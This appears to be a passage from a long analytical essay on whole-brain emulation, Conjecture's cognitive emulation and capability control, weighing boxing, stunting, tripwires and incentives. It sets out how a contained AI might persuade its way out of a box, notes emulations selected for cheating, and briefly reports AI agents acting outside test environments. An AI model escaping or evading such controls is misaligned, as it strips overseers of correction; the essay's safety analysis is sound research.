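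Byrnes illustrates the argument with a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error. The program starts with random moves and becomes an expert after a million rounds of updates to its network. Suppose trainers teach a second network, similar to a language model, to predict each move the program makes throughout this process, then freeze the second network's weights and let it play. It may imitate the program well at any stage covered by its training. But to keep improving as the program would, it would have to use only its own temporary activity to reproduce the effect of millions of permanent changes to a different network. Byrnes thinks no practical imitator could do this, though he grants that an ideal learner with unlimited computing power could, because it could consider every possible algorithm, including the program itself.

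He makes the same claim about people. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today or as he would be after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, because people at both stages have written plenty of text. It can't imitate the month of learning, at least not in a way that would carry over to a field nobody has written about. If he is right, a network distilled from an emulation's speech and actions would have the same weakness.

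Many researchers hope that a model can keep long notes instead of updating its weights. Byrnes challenges this with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks to read as it works. He predicts that it would fail at tricky problems that the books don't solve. Each concept depends on others, so a student has to understand matrices before eigenvectors make sense. A human student's brain changes as she reads, so a page that meant nothing to her in the first week makes sense in the fourth. The model has to interpret the books and its own notes afresh for every token it produces, with a fixed number of layers.

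Nobody has done this experiment, and one participant in the discussion of Byrnes's post disputes the prediction. The participant argues that a model could write an explanation of matrices that suited its own early layers, then build on it when it reached eigenvectors, and that reinforcement learning on long tasks could teach it to write such notes well. Byrnes answers that such notes are just more textbook material, and that no textbook could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra. The participant concedes that current models would probably fail but thinks that further scaling might be enough.

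The same participant's stronger reply, for anyone worried about an intelligence explosion, is that AI research may not need much learning of this kind. Its basic concepts already exist in statistics, computer science and machine learning, and models have absorbed them in training. Those concepts may be enough to find the improvements needed to automate the field. Byrnes himself thinks that people often recombine old knowledge when they appear to be learning. He says a person who had spent 100 years reading code around the clock could do eight-hour programming tasks without learning anything new. By that reasoning, a machine could do a lot of research before it needed a concept that nobody has had yet.

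The reassurance Byrnes's argument offers therefore depends on how far AI research can go with existing concepts. A model that proved a famous theorem with known methods would not refute him, but he would clearly be wrong if a group of models worked in isolation for the equivalent of a century and developed new sciences, as he thinks a group of human geniuses would.

Byrnes warns readers not to conclude from his argument that language models can't scale to superintelligence. He expects that somebody will eventually invent real continual learning, as a program that deliberately changes a model's weights. One commenter points to research at Sakana, a Japanese AI company, on networks that convert a document directly into a small update to a model's weights, though Byrnes doubts that this is the kind of learning he means. If a true continual learning method arrived late, there would be a hardware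 overhang and a large stock of knowledge as well, because developers could add the method to models that already contained most of what people had written, on chips that were already running them.

### Conjecture's cognitive emulation

Conjecture, a London AI safety company, tried to design AI that was deliberately limited to human ability. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed AI that would reason in humanlike steps, so that its builders could understand what it was able to do and keep it within those limits. The company wanted systems that were "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." It planned to emulate the logic of human reasoning without copying neurons. Each part could be a neural network or an ordinary program, provided that it did what a human mind would logically do at that step and had no hidden side effects.

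Conjecture used the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing why, which includes most machine learning and much human intuition. The builders of a cognitive emulation would use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it remained. This is the main difference from whole-brain emulation, whose inner workings people would not understand. People would trust a cognitive emulation because they understood how it worked, whereas trust in a brain emulation might depend on confidence in the copying process.

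Conjecture reasoned that people have long experience with minds of human ability. Laws, companies and security procedures rely on nobody being able to think far better than everyone else, which would no longer hold if an AI suddenly exceeded human limits. As a test, Conjecture suggested that replacing the people in any organisation with cognitive emulations should not much change how the organisation behaved. The company thought it could mostly leave out emotions and desires, and that users could direct the system at whatever problem they chose. It did not claim to prevent misuse or to produce a machine that was safe to leave unsupervised. It hoped that bounded systems would speed up research on how to make superintelligence safe before anyone deployed the first AGI.

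That hope depended on keeping up with developers who didn't accept such limits, and Conjecture admitted that its path to AGI was slower. It compared the two approaches to chess programs. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, required a lot of specialised human work, while AlphaZero taught itself and was far stronger. If other companies were building the equivalent of AlphaZero, a cautious company with a Deep Blue wouldn't stop them and would have little time to use its own system. In the online discussion of *Cognitive Emulation*, one critic said the plan was so disconnected from other safety work that it would matter only if Conjecture was "extraordinarily successful". Another participant preferred such gambles to safer projects with little chance of a large benefit.

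The rationale was also incomplete, because limiting each reasoning step to something humanlike does not limit how many steps a system takes or how many copies run. A million copies doing research, each with reasoning people can understand, could still transform AI in a year, and people don't have long experience with organisations that large and fast. To keep the whole system within familiar limits, its owners would also need to restrict its computing power, which is a form of stunting.

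In practice, the work moved toward business software. In *Conjecture*, a review of the company's first two years, co-founder Connor Leahy (2024) said the company was "all in" on cognitive emulation. By then that meant breaking tasks into simple building blocks, combining language models with ordinary software to perform each block without error, and assembling the blocks into larger tasks. Leahy conceded that such a system might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but said it would do ten simple tasks in order every time. The company was already working with its first business customers. A later product page, Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, offers to automate "real workflows" with components that use language models sparingly. Reliable office software is a much easier goal than a bounded AI that can do original safety research, and customers will pay for it whether or not it leads to such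 an AI.

In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing. As its critics had expected, the company had failed to displace the unrestricted systems it considered dangerous. This doesn't show that cognitive emulation is technically impossible, since companies fail for many reasons. Leahy became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that had campaigned for governments to halt AGI development.

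## Would an intelligence explosion led by humanlike minds be safer?

Conjecture hoped that humanlike reasoning would keep AI within familiar limits. Supporters of whole-brain emulation hope that a machine copied from a person would care about what people care about. If they are right, emulation could cause an intelligence explosion sooner and still lower existential risk. For example, an explosion in 2050 with a 10% risk of catastrophe would be better than one in 2060 with a 30% risk, unless people could use the extra ten years to make the later one just as safe.

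### Values that come with the copy

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon begins with the danger of other kinds of AI. A mind with goals rearranges the world to suit them, and a more intelligent mind can rearrange more of it. Most changes on a large enough scale would kill people, even if the mind bore them no ill will. Values differ starkly even between animal species, and those of machines could vary much more, so she compares designing a powerful AI that would leave human life intact to threading a needle. Nobody has to design an emulation's values. Programmers of conventional AI, by contrast, might have to specify ideas such as fairness and happiness in terms a machine could use, which Eth considers a Herculean task.

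AI researchers call a system aligned if it pursues the goals people want it to pursue. The critic of emulation research expects unfinished emulations to do great harm, but thinks a faithful, finished one would already be an aligned general intelligence, or mostly one. The critic would therefore accept the dangers of creating it. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) reviewed the field's proposals in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* and judged that the two most promising in the long term were building AI with a humanlike architecture and having AI learn people's values.

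Eth also thinks that mistakes with emulations would be easier to survive. Brains tolerate small disturbances, and psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people. An emulation's messy structure would make it slow to improve itself, so people would have time to stop a dangerous one. He adds that none of the world's seven billion existing human-level minds has taken over. This last point is weaker than it seems, because no human can become a thousand copies with a single aim.

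### Emulation as a platform for building safe AI

Salamon treats an age of emulations as temporary. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster, so she expects the age to end either in AGI or in a lasting halt to research. She thinks the present situation is also unstable, since it could lead to a controlled intelligence explosion, an uncontrolled one, totalitarianism or extinction, each of which would be hard to reverse. She therefore judges emulation by whether developing it first would make the controlled explosion more likely, and she thinks it probably would.

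One of her reasons concerns arms races, in which developers may neglect safety to save time. The United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building a nuclear bomb. If a country with a similar lead could run emulations at a thousand times human speed, the emulations would have four thousand subjective years to work out how to build AI safely before the rival caught up.

The 2026 memo's hardware estimates allow at most five times human speed, so a four-year lead would give each emulation at most 20 subjective years. Copying would help somewhat. At the end of 2027, 1% of the world's AI chips could run 50 emulations, which would give the leader 1,000 subjective years of research in total. The survey in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* asked respondents to imagine a much larger effort, in which emulation lets ten thousand top researchers work together on AI safety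 for 200 subjective years, or two million years of research in total, well before AGI. At five times human speed, that would take 40 years and 200 million H100 chips, twice the projected world supply for 2027.

Salamon's other main reason is that people know how people behave. A government could write safety procedures for emulations before the first one existed, which is much harder to do for an unfamiliar kind of mind. Once it had an emulation, it could test that person in a role repeatedly, restarting from the same saved state each time, until it found conditions in which the person was reliable. She illustrates this with the Panopticon, a prison design in which every inmate can be watched at any time, and acknowledges that the picture is dystopian and that moral objections might rule the method out.

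Some benefits would remain even without such control. People who expected to live indefinitely might care more about the distant future, and people who had already been through one radical technological change might take warnings about the next more seriously. Fast emulations would also have more time to think about what a new AI might do, since a three-month training run would feel like fifteen months to an emulation running at five times human speed.

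Conventional AI could supply research labour far more cheaply than emulations could, so the reason to prefer emulated researchers would be that people trusted them more. For that, people would have to be confident that an emulation was still the trusted person it was copied from.

### How small an error could change someone

Slightly wrong update rules could change an emulation, much as years on a drug can change a person. Even a genetic difference that changes one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, measurably affects how a person thinks. According to the memo, it is quite possible that the first uploaded person would be effectively drunk or insane.

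This evidence is less alarming for errors that stay within the range of ordinary human variation. Both variants of COMT are common, and people with either one are about equally fit to be trusted with important work. An emulation with only such errors might be a somewhat different person, but still a decent one. But nothing keeps an engineer's error within that range. And while a doctor can adjust a drug that has bad effects on a patient, a wrong update rule would act at every synapse for as long as the emulation ran. Every copy would have the same fault, and so might emulations of other people if the engineers used the same neuron models.

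*Superintelligence 27* summarises Bostrom's related worry that preserving a person's values may require a more accurate copy than producing a useful worker does. Suppose an emulated accountant does the accounts perfectly but feels a little less for other people each month. Her employer's tests would not detect the change, and after spending billions, the company might put her to work before anyone looked for it.

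Changes in an emulation's character would be difficult to detect. Known scanning methods destroy the brain, so testers could not question the original and the copy side by side. They could interview the volunteer at length beforehand and ask friends and family to judge the emulation afterward. Both methods would work best in the first weeks, but errors in the update rules would do most of their damage later. Experiments on mice would reveal gross failures of learning or maternal care, but little about a human conscience.

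### Selecting for intelligence

Even a perfect copy of a human brain would begin with only human ability. To lead an intelligence explosion, it would have to become more intelligent or build something more intelligent than itself. Making a person much more intelligent is a far larger intervention than giving them a drug, and nobody understands the brain well enough to predict what else would change.

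Selecting the best of many random variants doesn't require such understanding, but it favours whatever raises their test scores, which could include ambition, indifference to other interests, and a willingness to cheat, as well as intelligence. Most variants would be psychologically damaged, so the only emulations to volunteer would be those who could bear to create and discard large numbers of suffering copies of themselves.

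Small risks would add up over many rounds. If each round had a 2% chance of introducing a harmful change in values that the tests missed, the chance of at least one after twenty rounds would be

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%.$$

The 2% figure is invented, and a real process could do better. The owners could leave long gaps between rounds so that each improved generation had time to find ways to protect its values. They could also stop when the emulations were only somewhat more intelligent than people, and ask them to design a safe AI instead. Either plan fails if a competitor keeps going, so selection would be safer under strict regulation or a monopoly than in an open market.

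Eth expects emulations to resist value drift because they would not want to become people they would disapprove of. That is a good reason to expect them to refuse a single drastic edit to their minds, but a weaker reason to expect them to refuse a long series of small ones. An emulation whose last edit left her caring slightly less about strangers would have slightly less reason to object to the next.

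The result might be a superintelligence with mostly human but damaged values. This could be much better than an AI with no interest in people, because some of what people value would survive. It could also be worse, because even undamaged human brains are capable of malice, while an indifferent machine might kill everyone but would have no motive for cruelty.

Ordinary competition could change values even if no one deliberately tried to raise intelligence. Salamon cites an essay in which Bostrom imagines that employers could engineer job skills separately from the rest of the personality and leave out whatever was unprofitable. According to Eth, though, Hanson's account of an emulation economy gives at least weak reasons to expect emulations to be more patient, law-abiding and trustworthy than most people today, and more concerned with preparing for large disasters. But the same economy would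 be fiercely competitive, and Eth concedes that firms racing to build conventional AI might treat safeguards as luxuries.

### Power and isolation

Even an accurate, unedited copy of a human mind would have human faults. Bostrom doubts that human nature is a desirable template, and when Salamon said in her talk that emulations would have human values, she showed a picture of marching soldiers. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 27* suggests elephants as a better model because they are intelligent and don't hunt or make war. Another replies that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

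People are also often decent partly because they depend on others, can lose friends or go to prison, and aren't powerful enough to ignore everyone else. A successful emulation could be free of most of these constraints. The critic of emulation research describes such an emulation as very powerful and cut off from humanity, and worries that power would corrupt it even if it modified itself carefully. Psychologists' knowledge of ordinary people would be a poor guide to how such an emulation would behave.

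An emulation running at five times human speed would be isolated from the start. A friend's weekly call would feel as if it came every five weeks, and the friend would seem to talk at a fifth of normal speed. The emulation could slow down for company and lose research time, or live with a few other emulations. Ten would be enough for a small community, but they would need 200,000 chips on the memo's central estimate.

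Restarting an emulation from a saved state every week could limit the damage, because loneliness and power would have little time to change it. But it would also forget the week's work, except for what it wrote down. Research on AI safety takes months or years of accumulated learning, so the copies that people had most reason to trust would be among the least able to do it.

### Whom to upload first

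Choosing carefully whom to emulate might reduce some of these dangers. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) expect an emulation to become superintelligent and compare choosing the first one to choosing a god. They look for guidance in how institutions have selected judges, astronauts, DNA donors and the first patients to receive animal organs.

The project would accept only volunteers between 21 and 65, and would exclude anyone with a significant brain injury, a conviction for violence or one of several psychiatric diagnoses. It would look for compassion, contentment, little interest in power, and a talent for finding problems as well as solving them. It would advertise worldwide, then set long and deliberately tedious tests to discourage people who weren't serious. The finalists would live with the researchers for as long as the budget allowed, partly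 so the researchers could see past their best behaviour and partly so the finalists could change their minds.

Feygin and colleagues think the first emulations should work on safeguards for humanity. They would therefore prefer to upload several AI safety researchers at once, so that one who went wrong would not be the only emulation. They also bar the project's staff and their families, because colleagues might feel pressure to volunteer and could not judge each other objectively.

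Most of this is sensible, but the plan assumes that the volunteer will survive. Feygin and colleagues would provide lifelong support for someone whose private memories the research team could access, but known scanning methods would kill the volunteer. A healthy person who agreed to that would probably have an unusual tolerance for risk, which is a worrying trait in someone who will decide whether a new AI is safe to switch on. The project could instead scan the preserved brains of people who had died, but then it could not observe the candidates living together.

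The screening would also test people while they had no more power than those around them and every reason to behave well. It could reject someone with a history of cruelty, but it could not show how a kind and modest person would behave after ten subjective years as one of the most powerful minds in the world. Tedious tests might also favour the applicants who most wanted that power.

Eth is fairly optimistic about who would be chosen for uploading. He thinks more people would want to upload someone much more ethical than themselves than someone much less ethical, and that the first choices would probably follow a long public debate. If the volunteers came from different cultures and worked well together, he thinks they might begin to approximate what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. He recognises that market forces could later favour the most profitable workers instead.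 A government in an arms race would probably choose people more for loyalty than for kindness from the start.

### Which mind would be easier to inspect?

Everything so far compares emulations with an ideal, but people would have to choose between emulations and other AI. *Machine Smart*, a review of *Superintelligence* in Issues in Science and Technology, reports Bostrom's view that emulations are more likely to be like people, while an AI that programmers build from scratch has explicit design elements. The point about explicit design no longer fits the leading systems, since developers only partly understand how their language models work.

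The 2026 memo nevertheless argues that AI may be easier to trust than emulated people. Researchers can already see much more of what happens inside a language model than a human brain, and by the time anyone could emulate a person, researchers would have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing AI. It isn't obvious to the author that humans are as trustworthy, even without the strange circumstances of being an emulation.

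Part of this advantage would disappear once a person was emulated in software. Researchers could record every simulated neuron, stop the emulation at any moment and repeat an experiment exactly. But they would have years of experience with language models and none with emulated brains, which are much larger and more irregular. They could also retrain an AI whose goals turned out to be wrong, whereas an emulation's character would be hard to change without affecting the rest of its brain.

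Supporters of emulation can reply that humans have lifelong experience judging other humans. An emulation would get angry, embarrassed or bored for familiar reasons, whereas a language model can use the language of compassion whether or not anything like compassion affects what it does. According to the memo, language models already contain a rich model of human values. But knowing those values is different from sharing them, and a faithful emulation would already act on human values.

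The value of starting with humanlike minds depends on how well AI safety research goes. If researchers learn to check an AI's goals, they will have little need for a mind whose values they must trust without checking. Emulation appeals most to people who expect that research to fail, and Bostrom lists pessimism about controlling AI among the reasons to promote emulation.

### Two dangers instead of one

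Bostrom's main objection would apply even if the first emulations were trustworthy. A human brain's design limits how far anyone can improve it, so a well-designed conventional AI would eventually be more powerful. Emulations, or the people who owned them, would probably build one, which Bostrom calls the second transition. Humanity would have to survive the arrival of emulations and then that of conventional AI. If conventional AI came first and turned out well, the resulting superintelligence could manage the later arrival of emulations, so humanity would face only one dangerous transition.

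The second transition, from emulations to AI, might be milder than a transition to AI would be today. *Superintelligence 27* gives several of Bostrom's reasons. Emulations would be fast and numerous, and might by then be more intelligent than people, so a new AI would have a smaller advantage over them than over ordinary people. An AI is probably easier to control when its advantage over its controller is small. The group that developed emulation first would also have a longer lead, so it could build AI with less fear of being overtaken. Bostrom still finds it unclear whether emulation would lower the total risk.

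Eth thinks an intelligence explosion led by humanlike minds would be safer. He accepts that the second transition would be more dangerous than the first, but he expects a team of intelligent, ethical and fast-thinking emulations to handle it better than people would. He says that if such a team could not build a safe AI, biological humans would be even less likely to. Emulations could also give an AI far more feedback on its behaviour than people can in the same time, and they would lose less by waiting for a safer design.

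The argument relies on emulations being fast and numerous. Eth cites Hanson's estimate that they might typically think a thousand times faster than people. A few dozen emulations running at five times human speed would be a useful research group, but they would hardly narrow the gap between humanity and a superintelligence, and a rival could overtake them in months. Slower transitions also have a drawback, according to Bostrom, because several powers are more likely to have emulations or advanced AI at the same time and may compete in ways that make everyone less careful.

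In his article for The Conversation, Bostrom prefers to improve biological humans first, through genetic engineering and better institutions. More capable people would build machine intelligence sooner, but he thinks they would oversee it better. This would provide some of the benefit Eth hopes to get from emulations without adding a new kind of mind, although genetic changes would take a generation to have much effect.

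### Why emulation needs a pause on other AI

None of these benefits matters if somebody else builds a superintelligence before the emulations are ready. According to the memo, turning an emulated person into an aligned superintelligence would require everyone to stop improving conventional AI, which would be cheaper, more capable and easier to improve. The author doubts they would stop without a global moratorium.

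The length of the pause would depend on when it began. If AI could already do most of the necessary neuroscience by then, the first human emulation would take a year or somewhat more, by the memo's estimate. The emulations would then need further years to do anything useful. If governments stopped AI earlier, human scientists would have to do the work, and the pause might have to last for decades.

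The memo also estimates how much it would help to spend money on emulation in advance. Suppose a moratorium has a constant chance $h$ of collapsing each month, emulation takes $T$ months to complete, and earlier research shortens that by $\Delta$ months. The head start matters only if the moratorium collapses within those last $\Delta$ months, after the faster project has finished but before the slower one would have. The probability of that is approximately

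$$h\,\Delta\, e^{-hT}.$$

This probability is highest when $h = 1/T$, where it equals $\Delta/(eT)$. The memo takes $T$ to be 12 months and estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save about 0.3 months, which gives a maximum of 0.9%. It uses 0.3% as a more realistic figure, then multiplies this by a 1% chance that there is a moratorium and emulations prove useful, and by a 10-percentage-point reduction in existential risk if they arrive in time. This gives a risk reduction of about three in a million.

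The calculation relies on guessed inputs and assumes that the pause begins late. If it does, the calculation suggests that supporters of emulation would lose little by waiting until a pause was near, and would avoid helping other AI developers in the meantime. If the pause began earlier, groundwork could save years.

### When would a push for emulation lower the risk?

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Let $p$ be the probability that a push for emulation succeeds, so that emulations come before other advanced AI. Suppose the emulation stage then carries a 5% risk of existential catastrophe and the later transition to conventional AI carries 15%. The total risk after a success is

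$$1 - (0.95 \times 0.85) = 19.25\%.$$

If the push fails, brain-like AI arrives instead, with a risk of 40%. If nobody pushes, the risk is 30%. Pushing lowers the risk only if

$$0.1925\,p + 0.40\,(1-p) < 0.30, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{0.10}{0.2075} \approx 48\%.$$

The threshold moves a great deal when one number changes and the others stay the same.

| Change to the example | Push only if $p$ exceeds |
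|---|---|
| No change | 48% |
| Emulation stage carries 15% instead of 5% | 82% |
| Later AI stage carries 5% instead of 15% | 33% |
| Later AI stage carries 25% instead of 15% | 89% |
| Failure carries 32% instead of 40% | 16% |
| Failure carries 60% instead of 40% | 74% |
| Not pushing carries 20% instead of 30% | 96% |
| Not pushing carries 35% instead of 30% | 24% |

Eth and Bostrom disagree mainly about the later AI stage. The example assumes that emulated researchers would halve its risk, from 30% to 15%. If they reduced it only to 27%, the two stages together would be more dangerous than not pushing for emulation, so the push would not be justified even if it were certain to succeed.

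The row with a 32% risk after failure may be more realistic than the original example, because a failed push might not produce brain-like AI. If one failure in five produced it and the others changed nothing, the average risk after a failure would be 32%. Given the likely dates for emulation and AGI, $p$ is probably far below even 16% unless governments hold AI back. With $p$ at 2%, pushing would lower the risk only if fewer than about one failure in 45 led to brain-like AI.

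A long pause could raise $p$, perhaps to 40%. But brain-like AI would then become a more likely result of failure, since conventional AI would no longer be far ahead. If half of all failures produced it, the threshold would be 32%, and the push would be worthwhile. That calculation keeps the risk of not pushing at 30%, which assumes that nobody learns anything about AI safety during the pause. If the pause reduced that risk to 20%, and the risk of the later AI stage to 10%, the threshold would rise to about 65%. So even with a pause long enough to complete an emulation, the push would be worthwhile only if people expected little progress on the safety of other AI during it.

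## Boxing, stunting and other forms of capability control

Owners who cannot be sure of an emulation's values could still limit what it can do. *bostrom on superintelligence 6* (2014), one of a series of blog posts on Bostrom's book, describes the aim as a machine that cannot pose a threat whatever its motives. That would guard against much of what could go wrong with a humanlike mind, such as a copying error or a change of character after years of power. But most of the abilities that make an emulated researcher dangerous also make it useful.

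### Four ways to limit one researcher

Suppose a laboratory has emulated a talented AI researcher and asks her to design a better AI. *Superintelligence 13*, the reading group's notes on Bostrom's chapter about capability control, summarises his four kinds of control as boxing, incentive methods, stunting and tripwires.

Boxing restricts the researcher's contact with the outside world. The laboratory might run her on computers with no network connection and let her communicate only through typed reports to a few reviewers. She could still think about anything she liked. The laboratory can't cut off all contact, because it needs to receive the design it asked for.

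Incentive methods leave her able to misbehave but give her reasons not to. She might earn more running time or longer calls with friends by doing honest work, and lose them by breaking the rules. Bostrom also considers cryptographic rewards that a machine could not forge, and a machine that cares so little about the distant future that no long plan is worth the risk of detection. Neither idea suits a faithful copy of a person, who would want ordinary human things and be as patient as the original. Another of Bostrom's ideas is that a machine that suspects it is living in a simulation may behave as it thinks the simulation's owners would like. This fits her better, because an emulation would have excellent grounds for that suspicion.

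Stunting makes an emulated person less capable, even inside the box. A laboratory could run her slowly, limit her memory, or withhold recent chip research and her own emulation's code.

Tripwires shut down an emulated person only when she shows some sign of danger. The sign could be something she does, such as trying to copy her own files, or a sudden jump in her test scores. It could also be something in her thoughts, although nobody can yet read a plan from the firing of neurons. Bostrom suggests adding bait that would tempt only a machine with bad intentions.

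These methods are only one of several protections against catastrophe. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, draw a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to show which failures must coincide to cause an accident. In their tree, catastrophe occurs only if all six conditions hold, including that containment fails and that people fail to make the machine's goals safe.

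Such failures are not independent, so multiplying their overall probabilities can understate the risk. Suppose an emulation has a 20% chance of turning hostile, and that the box fails 30% of the time with a hostile emulation and 5% of the time with a cooperative one. The chance that the emulation turns hostile and the box fails is 20% of 30%, or 6%. Multiplying 20% by the box's average failure rate, which is 10%, would give only 2%. These numbers are invented, but any box will tend to look safer in trials with cooperative emulations than it would be with a hostile one.

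### Why nobody can fully seal a useful machine

Chalmers divides constraints on a machine into internal and external ones. Internal constraints concern the machine's structure, so they include stunting and any attempt to shape its values. External constraints, such as boxing, concern its relations with people.

He says little about machines with limited abilities, such as those that answer questions but have no goals. They might be a useful first step, but he expects that people will eventually build machines with abilities like ours, "if only through brain emulation". A faithful emulation would have goals from the moment it started running, so anyone who wants a machine without goals would have to build something else.

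Chalmers gives more attention to boxing. He imagines a leakproof singularity, in which AI develops inside a simulated world while people watch and decide whether to trust it. He argues that this ideal is unattainable:

1. A machine is useless unless people can at least observe it.
2. What they observe affects what they do, so some information and influence always get out.
3. The same people can give the machine more access to the world, and they will be tempted to, because it could do a great deal of good there.
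4. A superintelligence that understood people could work out how to persuade them.
5. Its builders would therefore have to keep information about people from getting in, which means no conversation, no human texts and as few clues as possible in the design of the simulated world.
6. Some clues would remain, so a superintelligence that wanted to get out almost certainly would.

An emulated person violates the fifth condition from the start, because her brain contains a lifetime's knowledge of other people. But the argument is about superintelligence, and an unedited emulation wouldn't be superintelligent. She would be about as persuasive as the person she was copied from, though she might have five times as long to think about each reply, and prisons hold most clever people. Boxing should therefore work best with the first faithful emulations and become less reliable as their owners make them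 more intelligent.

Chalmers also thinks that boxing is worthwhile in the early stages, even though it would fail later. Bostrom similarly said in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) that limits could be useful at first, but that nobody should expect them to hold a superintelligence even for a short time. Containment can also fail with much less capable machines. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that AI agents had acted outside their test environments.

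A simulated world could also make it harder for an emulation to edit itself. Chalmers describes a design in which one process simulates a world with simple physics and another runs the minds that live in it. Inhabitants who examined their own bodies would find no brains, and he expects them to conclude that the mind is separate from the physical world. A human emulation would probably not draw that conclusion, but she would still have no access to the data that encode her mind. The design would also take less computing power than simulating a whole physical world in detail. The disadvantage is that the emulation couldn't help engineers find and repair her own faults.

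Barrett and Baum count a machine that can only answer questions as another example of confinement. This restriction would help little if the machine were asked how to build a better AI, because a good answer could start an intelligence explosion even while the machine remained confined. It would be more useful for questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as whether a proposed design contains a particular flaw.

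### What each kind of stunting blocks

Emulations could speed up AI research, or become more capable themselves, by running faster, multiplying, accumulating experience or having their minds edited. Each form of stunting blocks only some of these routes.

| Limit | Route it blocks | Routes it leaves open | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower clock | Thinking faster than people | Copying, learning, editing | Research takes longer |
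| Cap on copies | A growing workforce of emulations | Speed, learning, editing | Most of the extra labour |
| Frozen learning | Getting better with experience | Speed, copying, editing | Work that requires mastering new ideas |
| Periodic resets | Long-term growth in skill | Speed, copying, editing between resets | Time spent catching up |
| Human limits on memory and reasoning | Abilities beyond the human range | Large numbers of human-level minds | Some advantages of being software |

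A slower clock mainly helps supervisors keep up. An emulation running at five times human speed does ten days of thinking over a weekend, compared with two at human speed. If thinking is the bottleneck in research, halving the clock speed of every emulation doubles the time that each improvement takes. Slowing the clock doesn't change $r$, so an explosion that would have accelerated still does, but half as fast. It also delays safety tests. A trial that takes ten weeks at five times human speed would take about a year at human speed.

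Halving the number of copies slows research less than halving the clock speed, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, half as many researchers make about two-thirds as much progress. A cap on copies is also easy to get around if there is no speed limit, since the owners could use more efficient software to run the same emulations faster, where the hardware allows it. With a speed limit but no cap, they could run more emulations instead.

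Fixing both would stop the workforce from growing. In the growth equation, $L$ would remain constant as software improved, and each doubling of $A$ would take $2^{\beta}$ times as long as the one before. If $\beta$ is 0.5, that is about 1.4 times, and the tenth doubling takes about 23 times as long as the first. Progress would continue but slow down instead of accelerating. This works only if the emulations don't become much better researchers and the laboratory doesn't use the chips it has saved to run some other AI.

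Freezing learning means running the researcher without the slower update rules, so experience could not improve her skills or gradually change her character. She could work only on short problems or from notes. This might not be enough to stop an intelligence explosion, because improvements to AI are stored in the laboratory's code rather than in her synapses. A long series of forgetful researchers could still build on one another's work if someone divided it into small enough tasks.

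With periodic resets, the owners let her learn for a while before restoring an earlier state. If she needs $d$ days to read her notes after each reset, and the resets are $P$ days apart, she loses a fraction $d/P$ of her time. One day of reading takes about 14% of her time with weekly resets and 3% with monthly ones. The reading would take longer as the project grew. Her supervisors would also have to read the notes, since anything she wrote there would survive the reset.

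Withholding knowledge is harder with an emulation than with a machine that learns from chosen data, because nobody knows how to remove a subject from a brain. One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 13* proposes a list of forbidden subjects, including weapons, genetics, chip design and programming. But an emulated AI researcher who had forgotten programming would be useless for AI research. A laboratory could get a similar result by copying someone who had never learned to program, but it would have to give that emulation work that doesn't require programming.

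Bostrom's general concern about stunting is that it is hard to make a machine capable enough to be useful but not capable enough to improve itself beyond its owners' control. With an emulation, it is also hard to adjust one ability without affecting others. Another participant compares this problem to the effects of drugs. Stimulants speed up the whole brain but can leave people angry, underfed or motivated to do the wrong things, whereas sedatives reliably reduce everything. The participant therefore recommends slowing the communication between a machine's parts. In an emulation, that would be like sedating the person. Slowing the clock is gentler because it delays every process equally, so the person would still think normally.

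### Artificial stupidity

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, propose holding an AGI to human limits in many respects at once, so that it is no more capable than an average person. They call a machine artificially stupid at a task when its designers deliberately reduce its ability to a person's level. Video game designers already do this when they make a computer opponent miss its first shot.

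Some of their limits apply to hardware. People can keep only about seven things in mind at once, so the machine would have a tiny working memory that pointed to two or three items in its long-term memory. Like a person, it would pause before processing a complex image and take longer over complicated choices. The researchers consider more than ten gigabytes of long-term storage unsafe, because the text of English Wikipedia takes up about twelve gigabytes when compressed, and a machine that stored all of it would know far more than any person.

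Other limits apply to software. The designers would forbid the machine to rewrite its own code, or encrypt the code to make that harder. They would also build in human biases. The planning fallacy, which leads people to underestimate how long projects will take, might spoil a plan to seize power. A preference for the status quo would incline the machine to do nothing. Functional fixedness, the tendency to see only the usual use of an object, might stop it from misusing the tools around it.

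The biases seem unlikely to provide much safety. People have all of them, and some have still planned successful coups and broken into computers. Functional fixedness would also make the machine a poor researcher. Trazzi and Yampolskiy expect the bandwagon effect, the tendency to adopt the views of one's group, to give the machine human values. But an emulation's group might be mostly its own copies. They acknowledge that biases can produce irrational behaviour and advise caution in using them.

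The storage limit is unsuitable for emulation. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's upper estimate for the brain's capacity is $10^{15}$ bits, or 125 terabytes, which is more than 12,000 times the maximum they would allow. The limit would also exclude Llama 3.1 70B, the language model Centaur was based on, because its weights take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each.

A faithful emulation would already have human biases and a human working memory. Unlike a person, though, it could speed itself up, copy itself and edit its own brain. The most useful parts of the proposal for an emulation are therefore the limit on computing speed and the ban on self-modification. Like Conjecture's cognitive emulation, the proposal limits each mind but not how many can work together.

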